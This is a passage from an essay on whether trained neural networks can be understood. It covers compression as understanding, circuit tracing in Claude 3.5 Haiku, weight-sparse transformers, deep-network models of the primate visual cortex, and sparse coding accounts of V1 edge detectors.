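Lillicrap and Kording treat compactness as necessary for understanding, "at least so far". Some theorists have gone further and equated the two, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin did when he wrote that "comprehension is compression". If he were right, the shortest description of a network would also be its best explanation, and for AlphaGo Zero that would be the training recipe.

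Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, reject the identity of understanding and compression. They compare two ways to shorten the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, without learning anything about planets. In their account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts relate, which lets a person predict new cases. A person doesn't have to store what they can predict, so compression is a by-product of understanding.

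They measure this with a standard formula. The cost of describing some data D with the help of a model M is

L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D|M) is the length of whatever the model fails to predict. Suppose a network has answered "vehicle" or "not a vehicle" for 1,000 photographs. A plain list of its answers takes 1,000 bits. A rule such as "yes if it has wheels" takes about 200 bits to write down. If it gets 950 of the answers right, recording the 50 exceptions takes about 290 more, for a total of 490. The rule is wrong in 5% of cases and still halves the description.

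The same arithmetic applies to a heavy tail of rules that each correct only a few exceptions. If a further rule also takes 200 bits but corrects only five exceptions, it shortens the list of exceptions by only about 20 bits. A short account would therefore stop after the first rule, but anyone who wants a perfect copy of the network has to keep adding many rules that take more bits to state than they save.

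Queloz and Beckmann's philosophical account supports a weaker version of Lillicrap and Kording's first premise, in which compactness is needed for the kind of understanding that people can hold in their heads and teach. Queloz and Beckmann think people favour short, principled models because human memory is small, experts have to show others that they can be trusted, and teachers have to pass on what they know. A system under pressure only to predict well doesn't need a short model. They expect it to end up with "opaque understanding", which is accurate prediction from a model too complex to communicate, and they put many current neural networks in this category.

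A compact description can still be hard to use. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Jean Nicod, who in 1917 reduced the axioms of propositional logic to a single formula with a single connective. Hardly anyone could use it for everyday reasoning, because ordinary statements become so long in that notation. They also call compression "promiscuous", since very different regularities can be used to shorten the same data. It therefore matters which regularities a short description captures, and a training script captures those of training.

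Their signs of understanding include predicting new cases and answering what-if questions. Someone who knows how McCoy and colleagues trained their copies of BERT can predict a good deal about the effect of a much higher learning rate, but not whether copy 37 will confuse the doctor with the lawyer. Lawrence and colleagues describe a similar test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Training recipes sometimes meet this standard, as with the prediction about GPT-4's counting, but nobody can foresee most of what a particular language model does from its recipe in this way.

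### Partial descriptions of trained networks

Lillicrap and Kording anticipate the objection that brains and networks might have simple summaries, just as temperature and pressure predict how a gas behaves as a whole even though nobody can list the state of every atom. They reply that the atoms in a gas are all alike and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from as far back as the animal's birth. They accept that a rough summary might help to predict something like eye movements, but argue that no compact model could do what the brain does in a world that has no compact description.

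This is a persuasive argument that no compact replacement for the network exists, but most explanations have a more modest aim. A short account of how a cash register adds is possible even though its parts are all different. An explanation can also describe a mechanism without listing the facts it uses. Circuit researchers mostly aim for such partial descriptions.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered Austin. The researchers found that features (patterns of activity that stand for something) for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered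 Sacramento. The mechanism can be summarized in one line as "find the state, then find its capital". The long list of cities and states is the part that Lillicrap and Kording rightly call incompressible. The one-line summary is also incomplete, because a more direct route from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time.

The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. The researchers train a "replacement model" in which features that people can often interpret replace the original model's neurons. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, which shows which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They add error terms to account for what the replacement gets wrong. They also copy, without explaining, the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words.

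The coverage is limited. Ameisen and colleagues tested a small model on a set of prompts from which they had removed the easiest cases, and their best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of them. Pruning a graph typically removes nine-tenths of its nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The description is compact only for one prompt at a time, because the replacement model behind it has 30 million features.

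Even so, the graphs showed something that most people would not have predicted from the recipe. Although Anthropic's model was trained to predict text one token at a time, it sometimes represented possible last words for a rhyming couplet before it began the second line. In one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed these features and switched on one for "green", the likely final word changed. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

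In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained networks that are easier to describe, instead of looking for simple descriptions of ordinary networks. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity.

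One model needed 12 nodes and 9 connections to decide whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detected the opening quotation mark, another identified whether it was single or double, and an attention head carried that information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit badly damaged performance on the circuit's task, which confirms that the model was using it.

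Gao and colleagues were also able to predict mistakes from a second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the threshold is 0.15.

- A plain list of 10 tokens has one opening bracket. The average is 0.1, and the model correctly closes one bracket.
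- A nested list of 10 tokens has two. The average is 0.2, and the model correctly closes two.
- A nested list of 20 tokens also has two, but the average is now 0.1, so the model should wrongly close only one.
- A plain list that follows a comment with a stray opening bracket, 10 tokens in all, gives 0.2, so the model should wrongly close two.

The real model made both kinds of mistake. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method. A partial description can therefore be short and still predict behaviour on new inputs, the qualities Lillicrap and Kording valued in recipes.

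These results also weaken the premise that trained networks are incompressible because the world is complicated. Gao and colleagues changed the training recipe, and the circuits became much smaller at the same performance, so some of the complexity inside ordinary networks must come from how people train them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks.

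Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

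None of this meets Lillicrap and Kording's own test for an intermediate language. A programmer could set the 9 connections of the quotation-mark circuit by hand, but nobody can write down a whole language model that way. Their conclusion still holds for complete descriptions of large networks, but not for single behaviours. Researchers can now describe some of these in a few lines, and from those descriptions they learned things about the network that they had not learned from its training recipe.

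## Explaining the visual system by objective, learning rule and architecture

Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work. *A Deep Learning Framework for Neuroscience* (Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) suggests what to look for. People who design an artificial neural network specify its objective, learning rule and architecture, and the paper proposes that neuroscientists identify the same three things in brains. The objective might be to predict what the animal will see next. The learning rule would describe how synapses change with experience, and the architecture would describe which kinds of cell connect to which.

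Neuroscientists have more often recorded from a cell, found out what makes it fire, and described that in words. This worked well for cells that respond to edges but much less well deeper in the brain. Richards and colleagues accept, for reasons close to Lillicrap and Kording's compressibility argument, that many cells may have no short description. They hope instead for a short account of how the responses arise. If a network with a certain objective, learning rule and architecture develops responses like the brain's, those three things help explain the responses, even if nobody can say in a sentence what each cell does.

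A training recipe also includes data, which Richards and colleagues don't count as a fourth component. They instead use the environment to narrow down which objectives and architectures are worth considering. No learning procedure does well on every conceivable problem, so a brain needs inductive biases that suit the problems its species actually meets. Leaving data out is reasonable for animals, since nobody designs the world they grow up in, but it is less obviously reasonable for artificial networks, whose designers choose every training image.

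Richards and colleagues don't claim that the framework covers everything in the brain. One of their caveats is that some plasticity rules may follow no gradient. A rule can be useful without computing the gradient exactly. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), so gradient descent moves them in the direction (−3, −4). A cruder rule that moves them by a small multiple of (1, −1) still lowers the objective, because 3 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = −1 is negative. But synapses may also change for other reasons, such as keeping a cell's activity within a workable range. If those changes lower no objective, an objective can't explain them.

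### Predicting cells in the monkey's visual cortex

Object recognition has been the main test of this approach, and the best-known experiment came five years before the framework. In monkeys and people, signals from the eyes pass through the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Cells in V1 respond to edges, while many cells in IT respond to particular kinds of object, wherever the object is and whichever way it faces.

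Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded the responses of 168 sites in IT to 5,760 images. The images showed objects from eight categories, such as faces, chairs and boats, at various sizes, positions and angles on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers then scored thousands of artificial networks on how well a simple classifier could name an object's category from the network's output, and on how well the network predicted the responses in IT. To measure the second, they found the weighted sum of the network's outputs that best matched each site's responses to some of the images, and tested that sum on the others.

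The filter weights in these networks were random rather than learned, and the researchers varied 57 parameters covering the architecture and the ranges of the random weights. Among 2,016 networks picked at random, those better at recognising objects also tended to predict IT better (correlation 0.55). Among 2,043 networks from a search for good recognition, the correlation was 0.78. The best of these predicted IT as well as networks from a separate search for good IT prediction, although the search for good recognition used no brain data.

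The team then searched for a stronger network, using different objects and backgrounds from those in the test. The top layer of the resulting four-layer network predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the variation in a site's responses that isn't noise), nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. A hypothetical observer who knew every image's category predicted the responses significantly less well, so category knowledge alone could not account for the result. Yamins and colleagues conclude that the recognition task and the layered architecture produce IT-like responses only in combination.

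The experiment therefore supports explaining the visual system by its objective and architecture. It provides almost no evidence about the learning rule, because a search over architectures is closer to evolution than to an animal's learning, as Poggio distinguishes the two.

### Better recognition stopped helping

The 2014 result suggested that networks would continue to model IT better as they became more accurate. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 135 networks, using recordings from two monkeys. The networks included convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, and vision transformers, a newer architecture with less built-in structure. As accuracy on ImageNet rose, prediction of IT got worse. A network with 84.9% accuracy predicted the cells' responses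 no better than one with 74.3%.

The recordings covered only 14 images per monkey and came from parts of IT that respond most strongly to faces. The networks were pretrained, so they differed in many ways at once. But Linsley and colleagues found the same trend in three other sets of IT recordings on Brain-Score, a public benchmark.

Their recordings also showed that the cells responded strongly to the parts of each picture containing faces, other objects or cues that go with faces. The best-fitting units in one of the most accurate networks instead responded strongly to the background. Backgrounds are a legitimate clue in ImageNet, where, for example, a boat is usually on water. The objective rewarded correct labels, and the networks got better at labeling by using features that the monkeys' cells did not share.

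Linsley and colleagues partly repaired this by changing the objective. In simplified form, their "neural harmonizer" trains a network to lower

recognition error + λ × mismatch between the network's important pixels and people's

where λ sets the weight of the second term. A pixel is important to a network if a small change to it would change the answer. For people, the researchers used 200,000 images on which players of an online game had marked the informative parts. Six networks trained this way predicted IT significantly better than any of the others. Linsley and colleagues infer that the training methods and data are more to blame for the mismatch than the architectures.

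That is probably right, but the repair weakens the original explanation, which was that IT responds as it does because animals need to recognise objects. A network that learns to recognise objects using the features people use has already been given some of what the task was supposed to explain.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided the problem of ready-made networks by training more than 600 of their own, varying size, architecture and the number of images. They compared the networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and also with primates' behaviour, checking whether a network confuses the same objects that primates do. Each score has a maximum of 1. They fitted a curve to each:

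neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations. Putting some values into the curves gives:

| Operations in training | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^22 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The second thousandfold increase adds only 0.04 to the neural score but 0.21 to the behavioural one. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested, so the prediction of perfect behavioural alignment in the limit deserves little weight. They also find that neural alignment levels off, whereas Linsley and colleagues find that it falls. The two studies used different cells and different networks, but either result contradicts the link between accuracy and similarity to the brain that the 2014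 study suggested. A network can make more of the mistakes that primates make without its internal activity becoming more like theirs.

### Several objectives fit the same cortex

Gokce and Schrimpf's networks also became more alike as they trained. Convolutional networks resembled the visual cortex quite well even with random weights. Vision transformers started lower and needed more data, but ended up at about the same level. Networks trained without labels, by learning to match altered copies of the same image, reached a similar plateau. If many architectures and training methods lead to the same score, we can't use the score to tell which ones the brain uses.

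Other objectives do at least as well in some visual areas. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* describes a network that learns to predict the next moments of a film from the preceding ones. It predicts V1's responses to natural films at least as well as networks trained to recognise images do. The model in *A Unifying Principle for the Functional Organization of Visual Cortex* learns without labels and has a second objective that encourages nearby units on a simulated sheet of cortex to respond similarly. It predicts how cells are laid out across several visual areas, which training a network only to name objects would not be expected to achieve.

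The choice of task still matters for some properties. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares many networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different task. For most tasks, V4 matched a later layer than V1 did, as expected from their order in the brain. For a few, such as finding edges or solving jigsaws, both areas matched the same layer. The same happened in an untrained network, so the architecture alone didn't put the areas in the right order.

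### Narrowing the channel out of a model retina

An experiment that changes one part of the recipe gives stronger evidence than a correlation across hundreds of networks. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) ran such an experiment to explain why receptive fields, the patterns of light that cells respond to, differ between the retina and V1. The cells that carry signals out of the retina mostly respond to a spot that is brighter or darker than its surroundings, while V1 cells respond to edges at a particular angle.

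A spot detector of this kind could give a weight of +8 to one pixel and −1 to each of its eight neighbours. If all nine pixels have a brightness of 5, it computes 40 − 40 = 0. If the central pixel has a brightness of 9 and the others 1, it computes 72 − 8 = 64. Unlike an edge detector, it has no preferred angle.

Lindsey and colleagues built a network with two layers for the retina and further layers for the visual cortex, and trained the whole network to sort small greyscale photographs into ten categories. They varied the number of channels leaving the retina, each of which is one filter applied across the image. Restricting this number represents the optic nerve, which has room for only a limited number of fibres. For each architecture, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights. With 32 channels, the retina's output cells mostly detected edges. With four, two or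 one, these cells detected spots, and edge detectors appeared in the next layer.

They then tested which property of the narrow layer mattered. Cutting the number of channels reduces both the number of cells and the number of cell types, so they built a version in which every cell could have its own filter but the total number of cells stayed small. Spot detectors still appeared, which suggests that the small number of cells was responsible. When they added a second narrow layer to represent the relay station between retina and cortex, spot detectors appeared in both narrow layers, and edge detectors appeared only where the network widened again. The result also held when they changed how cells adjust their sensitivity. It did not hold when the cortex had no convolutional layers, because the retina's receptive fields then varied from run to run and were hard to interpret.

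The same model links the retina's processing to the size of the brain. When the model had many cortical layers, its retina passed on a fairly faithful image, but when it had few, the retina discarded more of the image and picked out features useful for the task. Lindsey and colleagues note that the most common output cells in the primate retina behave almost like pixels, while the most common type in the mouse seems to detect predators overhead. Biologists already knew this, so it is weaker evidence for the model than a successful new prediction would be. The model also predicts that small vertebrates such as frogs and salamanders should do more complicated processing in the retina than large ones, which researchers could check species by species.

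Retinas do not learn from labelled photographs, and Lindsey and colleagues present training as a stand-in for natural selection. Their experiment shows that a narrow channel would be enough to favour spot detectors, given their task. This result does not depend on brains using gradient descent, so the experiment again leaves the learning rule largely untested.

### Faces and objects in one network

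People have patches of cortex that respond much more to faces than to anything else. One possible reason is that a single system can't recognise both faces and objects well. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained on faces did poorly on objects. Networks they trained on both tasks did well on both by separating into one system for faces and another for objects.

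Nancy Kanwisher, who worked on the study, told MIT News, in *An optimized solution for face recognition*, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." That is true of the architecture, but the data contained many faces and the objective rewarded telling them apart. The new result was that the network separated the tasks, although nothing in its architecture or training required it to, and the researchers had to look inside the network to find this out. The early layers remained shared, as they seem to be in the brain, and only the later ones specialised.

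Separation was not inevitable either. According to a summary of *A computational explanation for domain specificity in the human brain*, networks trained on objects together with food or cars separated less. The summary describes this as a match with the brain, which apparently had no specialized areas for food or cars. But in 2022, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher reported a part of the human visual cortex that responds selectively to food, which makes the match less exact.

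In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied when modules specialise in much simpler networks. Dividing a network into modules did not guarantee that the modules would do different jobs. They specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network had few resources. An explanation of the face areas therefore has to include the environment and the brain's limited resources as well as the tasks.

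### The effect of the images

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared 224 networks with scans of people's brains. As far as possible, each comparison varied only one factor: the architecture, the task, or the training images (the "visual diet"). Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well, as did networks trained on quite different tasks. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

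Conwell and colleagues used ready-made networks, which are hard to match perfectly, whereas Gokce and Schrimpf trained networks from scratch. They estimated that more data could raise alignment to at most 0.46 with ImageNet and 0.48 with EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million images chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. Training on photographs of places gave lower alignment than either collection would predict at the same scale, and training on handwritten digits gave barely higher alignment than no training. The choice of training images seems to matter a lot when the collection is narrow, but much less between two large and varied collections of objects.

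Even so, a framework that lists only objective, learning rule and architecture would miss training data, the factor that best accounted for the differences between Conwell's networks. Richards and colleagues could reply that animals of one species see much the same world, and that a factor which hardly varies can't explain differences between them. That works for differences between ordinary monkeys, but the environment could still help explain what they have in common. In 2017 Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face patches. This is about as close as biology gets to counterfactual retraining with different data.

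### "Why" questions and shared causes

Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) defend this use of networks in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*. Neuroscientists ask how the brain does something much more often than why it does it that way. Networks let them test possible answers to the second question. If a network optimised for a task develops the same peculiarity as people who do that task, and a network optimised for something else doesn't, the peculiarity may result from the task.

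People are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces, which psychologists had taken as a sign that face recognition is special. In 2023 Dobs and colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained to recognise faces, but not in networks trained to recognise objects. A network trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones, and a network trained to tell cars apart did worse on upside-down cars. The weakness seems to come from learning to make fine distinctions among things usually seen one way up, and to have little to do with faces in particular.

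This sort of explanation doesn't require the network and the brain to work alike inside. Birds and bats both have wings because both fly, although their wings have different structures. But a network can show only that a task would be enough to produce a property. To find out whether the task did produce it in the brain, we need evidence about the animal's history, which is why the monkeys that never saw faces are so useful.

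The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that a network can predict brain responses well while having little in common with biological vision. Suppose a cell responds to the shape of a dog and a unit in a network responds to fur. If fur and dog shapes occur together in 95 of 100 ordinary photographs, the unit predicts the cell's response correctly 95 times. On pictures of plastic dogs and furry cushions, it would be wrong every time. Most benchmarks use images that don't separate such features. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test hypotheses as psychologists do, by varying one feature at a time, and they say that deep networks explain almost none of the results of such experiments.

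In replies published alongside their paper, Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so one network's failure is evidence against its own recipe but not against others. DiCarlo and colleagues argued that vision science needs models that can make a prediction for any image, and common tests to compare them. Both points are fair, but neither shows that we can infer a shared cause from a high score on today's tests. Conwell and colleagues had a similar worry about their own results, because many of their networks predicted brain activity equally well despite clear differences in their representations. This suggests that the usual methods of comparison are too flexible.

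Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) show in *Representation biases* how that can happen. They discuss a small network trained to compute two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. It computed both perfectly on new examples, but the simple property accounted for more than 50% of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the complicated one for about 5%. A second network that computed only the simple property still looked very similar to the first by a standard measure. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why different architectures match the brain about equally well, since the comparisons may mostly pick up simple or common features that networks would learn under any objective.

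The bias can also make similar systems look different. Networks trained on the same complicated properties sometimes resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on simple ones, because there are several ways to represent a complicated property. A low score doesn't prove that two systems compute different things. Lampinen and colleagues still think that comparing representations is useful, but they count a pattern of activity as a representation only if changing it also changes behaviour in the expected way. Researchers can change the activity of any unit in an artificial network, but of only a small fraction of the cells in a monkey's cortex.

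## Sparse coding and the edge detectors of the visual cortex

Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues got edge detectors by training a network to name the contents of photographs. A much older explanation, which doesn't involve labels, is that V1 has edge detectors because the visual system encodes natural images efficiently, and an efficient code for natural images consists mostly of edges. This is one of the most successful attempts to derive a network's features from an objective. However, many other objectives produce the same features, so the edge detectors alone are weak evidence for any one of them.

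### Efficient coding in the retina

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, thought that researchers studying the senses were like someone who could describe a bird's wing in detail but did not know that birds fly. They had facts about the cells but few ideas about what the cells were for. Barlow suggested that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Researchers now call this the efficient coding hypothesis.

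Redundancy is the part of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused:

redundancy = 1 − (information carried ÷ capacity)

Barlow treated nerve impulses as the resource to save, so an efficient relay gives the commonest messages the fewest impulses. His example has two incoming fibres, A and B, and two outgoing ones, X and Y. Here it is with invented frequencies for 100 moments, in which B rarely fires without A:

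| Input | Moments | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 80 | 0 | Neither fires | 0 |
| A alone | 12 | 12 | X alone | 12 |
| A and B | 7 | 14 | Y alone | 7 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | | 21 |

The relay saves six impulses and loses no information, because every input still has its own output. X now fires whenever exactly one of A and B is active, so its firing can't be described in terms of A alone or B alone. Barlow therefore predicted that cells might respond to rather complex features of their input. He also predicted that they would respond weakly to usual stimuli, and that the code would change when the probabilities of the stimuli change.

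He did not say how a nervous system would find such a code. Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, worked out what the code should look like in the retina. *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) goes through the derivation step by step. Neighbouring points in a scene are usually about equally bright, so neighbouring light receptors send mostly the same signal. The variation in natural images is mostly coarse, and its amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles per degree of the visual field. If the amplitude is 1 at one cycle per degree, it is 1/2 at two cycles and 1/4 at four. A filter that amplifies these by 1, 2 and 4 makes them equal. This is called whitening, and it removes the correlations between pairs of outputs. Such a filter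 compares each point with its surroundings, much as the spot detectors in the model retina do.

Whitening also amplifies noise, especially at high frequencies. Photons arrive at random, which adds noise of about the same strength at every frequency, so the best filter whitens only up to a certain frequency and then falls off. In dim light the noise is relatively stronger, so the retina should average over an area instead of comparing each point with its surroundings. Atick found both effects in measurements from cats and monkeys. The formula has adjustable parameters for the noise and the optics of the eye, but it predicts the shape of a curve and how the curve changes with the light, which is much more specific than predicting that some cells will detect spots.

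A later test on individual cells gave a more mixed result. Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, recorded from 152 output cells in salamander retinas during natural films. The cells' firing rates were less correlated than the films, but still significantly so.

### Olshausen and Field's model

Whitening can't explain the edge detectors in V1, because many different codes whiten the input equally well. If you replace two uncorrelated outputs of equal variance with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the new outputs are also uncorrelated and have equal variance. The same is true of any other rotation.

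Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, chooses a code by finding the directions in which the images vary most. Olshausen and Field show in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) that, for patches of natural images, the resulting patterns spread across the whole patch, and most look nothing like any known receptive field in the cortex. The method gives identical-looking patterns for noise that has the same mix of coarse and fine variation as natural images but no edges, because it only uses correlations between pairs of pixels, and an edge involves many pixels at once.

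Their own model builds each image from a set of patterns, which they call basis functions:

image = a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + a₃ × pattern₃ + …

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on are the activities of the model's units. Olshausen and Field guessed that natural images have sparse structure, so that a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe any one image. They looked for patterns and activities that minimise

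E = sum over pixels of (image − reconstruction)² + λ × sum over units of S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term measures how badly the patterns reproduce the image. The second is a penalty on activity, where S is a function such as the absolute value or log(1 + x²), σ sets the scale, and λ sets how much sparsity matters. Training alternates between two updates:

1. With the patterns fixed, the algorithm finds the activities that minimise E for each image. A unit's activity depends on how well its pattern matches the image, minus whatever overlapping patterns already account for, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. With the absolute value as S, a penalty strength (λ/σ) of 2 and a single pattern of length 1, a match of 3 gives an activity of 2, and a match of 0.5 gives no activity at all.
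2. With the activities fixed, the algorithm adjusts each pattern by gradient descent. The change in patternᵢ is proportional to the average of aᵢ × (image − reconstruction), so the active patterns take on some of what the reconstruction missed.

Olshausen and Field also kept rescaling the patterns so that every unit's activity had the same variance. Otherwise, the algorithm could reduce the penalty by doubling every pattern and halving every activity, which would not make the code any sparser.

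A small example shows how the penalty selects a set of patterns. Suppose an image has only two pixels, so each image is a point on a plane and the patterns are a pair of axes. The point (1, 0) has activities of 1 and 0 on the original axes, a total of 1. On axes turned by 45 degrees, its activities are 0.71 and 0.71, a total of 1.41. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, so methods based on variance can't distinguish the two pairs. The penalty is lower for whichever pair most of the data lie along. If the points are spread evenly round a circle of radius 1, the average total is 1.27 for every pair of axes, so no pair has a lower penalty than another. Sparsity therefore determines the patterns only when the data have sparse structure.

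Olshausen and Field trained on ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. They first applied a filter that whitened the images up to a certain frequency and weakened higher frequencies, similar to the one Atick derived for the retina. They then cut out patches of 16 × 16 pixels and used them to train 192 patterns, starting from random values. The patterns settled after about 4,000 updates, each based on 100 patches.

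The vast majority of the patterns became small edge detectors, each with a particular position, angle and scale. V1's simple cells, which respond to a light or dark edge at a particular place and angle, have similar receptive fields. But the learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells, and they responded to a somewhat narrower range of spatial frequencies.

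In the same paper, Olshausen and Field ran the algorithm on artificial images as a control. When the images were made of a few random pixels, it learned single pixels. When they were made of a few gratings, which are stripes across the whole patch, it learned gratings. The objective was the same each time, so the edges must come partly from the photographs. This is in effect a counterfactual retraining experiment, and the results fit Barlow's prediction that the code depends on the probabilities of the stimuli.

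### Other ways to get edges

Objectives other than sparseness also produce edge detectors, so the result does not establish that V1 has them because it maximises sparseness. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent outputs, learns edge detectors from natural images. In 2011 Saxe and colleagues reported that several unsupervised learning methods account for the receptive fields of cells in more than one sensory system. Networks trained to classify photographs, including the one that won ImageNet in 2012, also learn edge filters.

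Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explain much of this agreement. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. In the nonlinear version, a cell's weights change in proportion to

input × f(weighted sum of the inputs)

where the function f combines the cell's response to its input with its synapses' reaction to that response. Brito and Gerstner show that sparse coding with one unit comes down to this rule, plus a step that keeps the weights from growing. Standard algorithms for ICA and several models of real synapses also follow it, with different choices of f.

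If f(u) = u³, the rule raises the average fourth power of the output. One filter might always output 1 or −1, while another outputs 0 three-quarters of the time and 2 or −2 otherwise. Both have a variance of 1, but the average fourth power is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so the rule favours the second. An edge filter on natural images behaves much more like the second, because most patches have no edge in the right place and a few have a strong one. With f(u) = u, the rule raises only the variance, so on whitened images it favours neither filter.

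Brito and Gerstner tried ten choices of f on whitened natural images, along with the negative of each. Seven of the ten produced small oriented edge filters, and the negatives of those seven produced random-looking patterns. The other three, which were linear or symmetric, did not produce oriented filters with either sign. They argue that about half of all possible functions should produce edge filters. An edge filter therefore suggests that learning favoured outputs that are usually near zero and occasionally large, but it doesn't show whether the purpose was a sparse code, independent outputs or something else. They conclude that the evidence leaves what Marr called the computational level undetermined.

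Their results also weaken one of the usual explanations for edge detectors, that a large population of cells has to share the work so that few are active at once. In 50 separate runs, a single model neuron trained by itself mostly learned a horizontal or vertical edge at a random position. Competition between neurons instead explains why their filters cover different positions and angles.

The data and their preparation often made more difference than the objective. When Brito and Gerstner whitened the images only approximately, with the filter from the original sparse coding work, small networks learned patterns that stretched across most of the patch, while a network of 1,000 neurons learned more local ones. They also simulated a squint by giving a neuron image patches from two eyes that looked at different places. The neuron learned to respond to only one eye, as cells do in animals raised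 with a squint.

### Cells the models missed

Even if many objectives predict edge detectors, the exact shapes of the filters might distinguish between those objectives. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, compared the shapes predicted by sparse coding and ICA with those of 70 simple cells in macaque monkeys. He showed the monkeys rapid sequences of striped patterns and worked out which arrangement of light and dark drove each cell. He measured 107 cells but discarded 37 because the monkeys' eyes might have moved, and even a tiny movement would blur the result.

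Both theories predicted that edge detectors would appear, but gave their receptive fields too many alternating light and dark bands. Neither produced a common type of cell that responds to coarse blobs of light at almost any angle. The discrepancy in bands was already visible in the 1996 results, because the filters responded to a narrower range of frequencies than real cells do, and such filters tend to have more bands.

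In 2007 Rehn and Sommer repaired the model with a network that penalizes the number of active units instead of their total activity. Total activity is the same whether one unit has an activity of 4 or four units have an activity of 1 each, but the second case has more active units. Their network reproduced the full variety of receptive fields, including the blobs.

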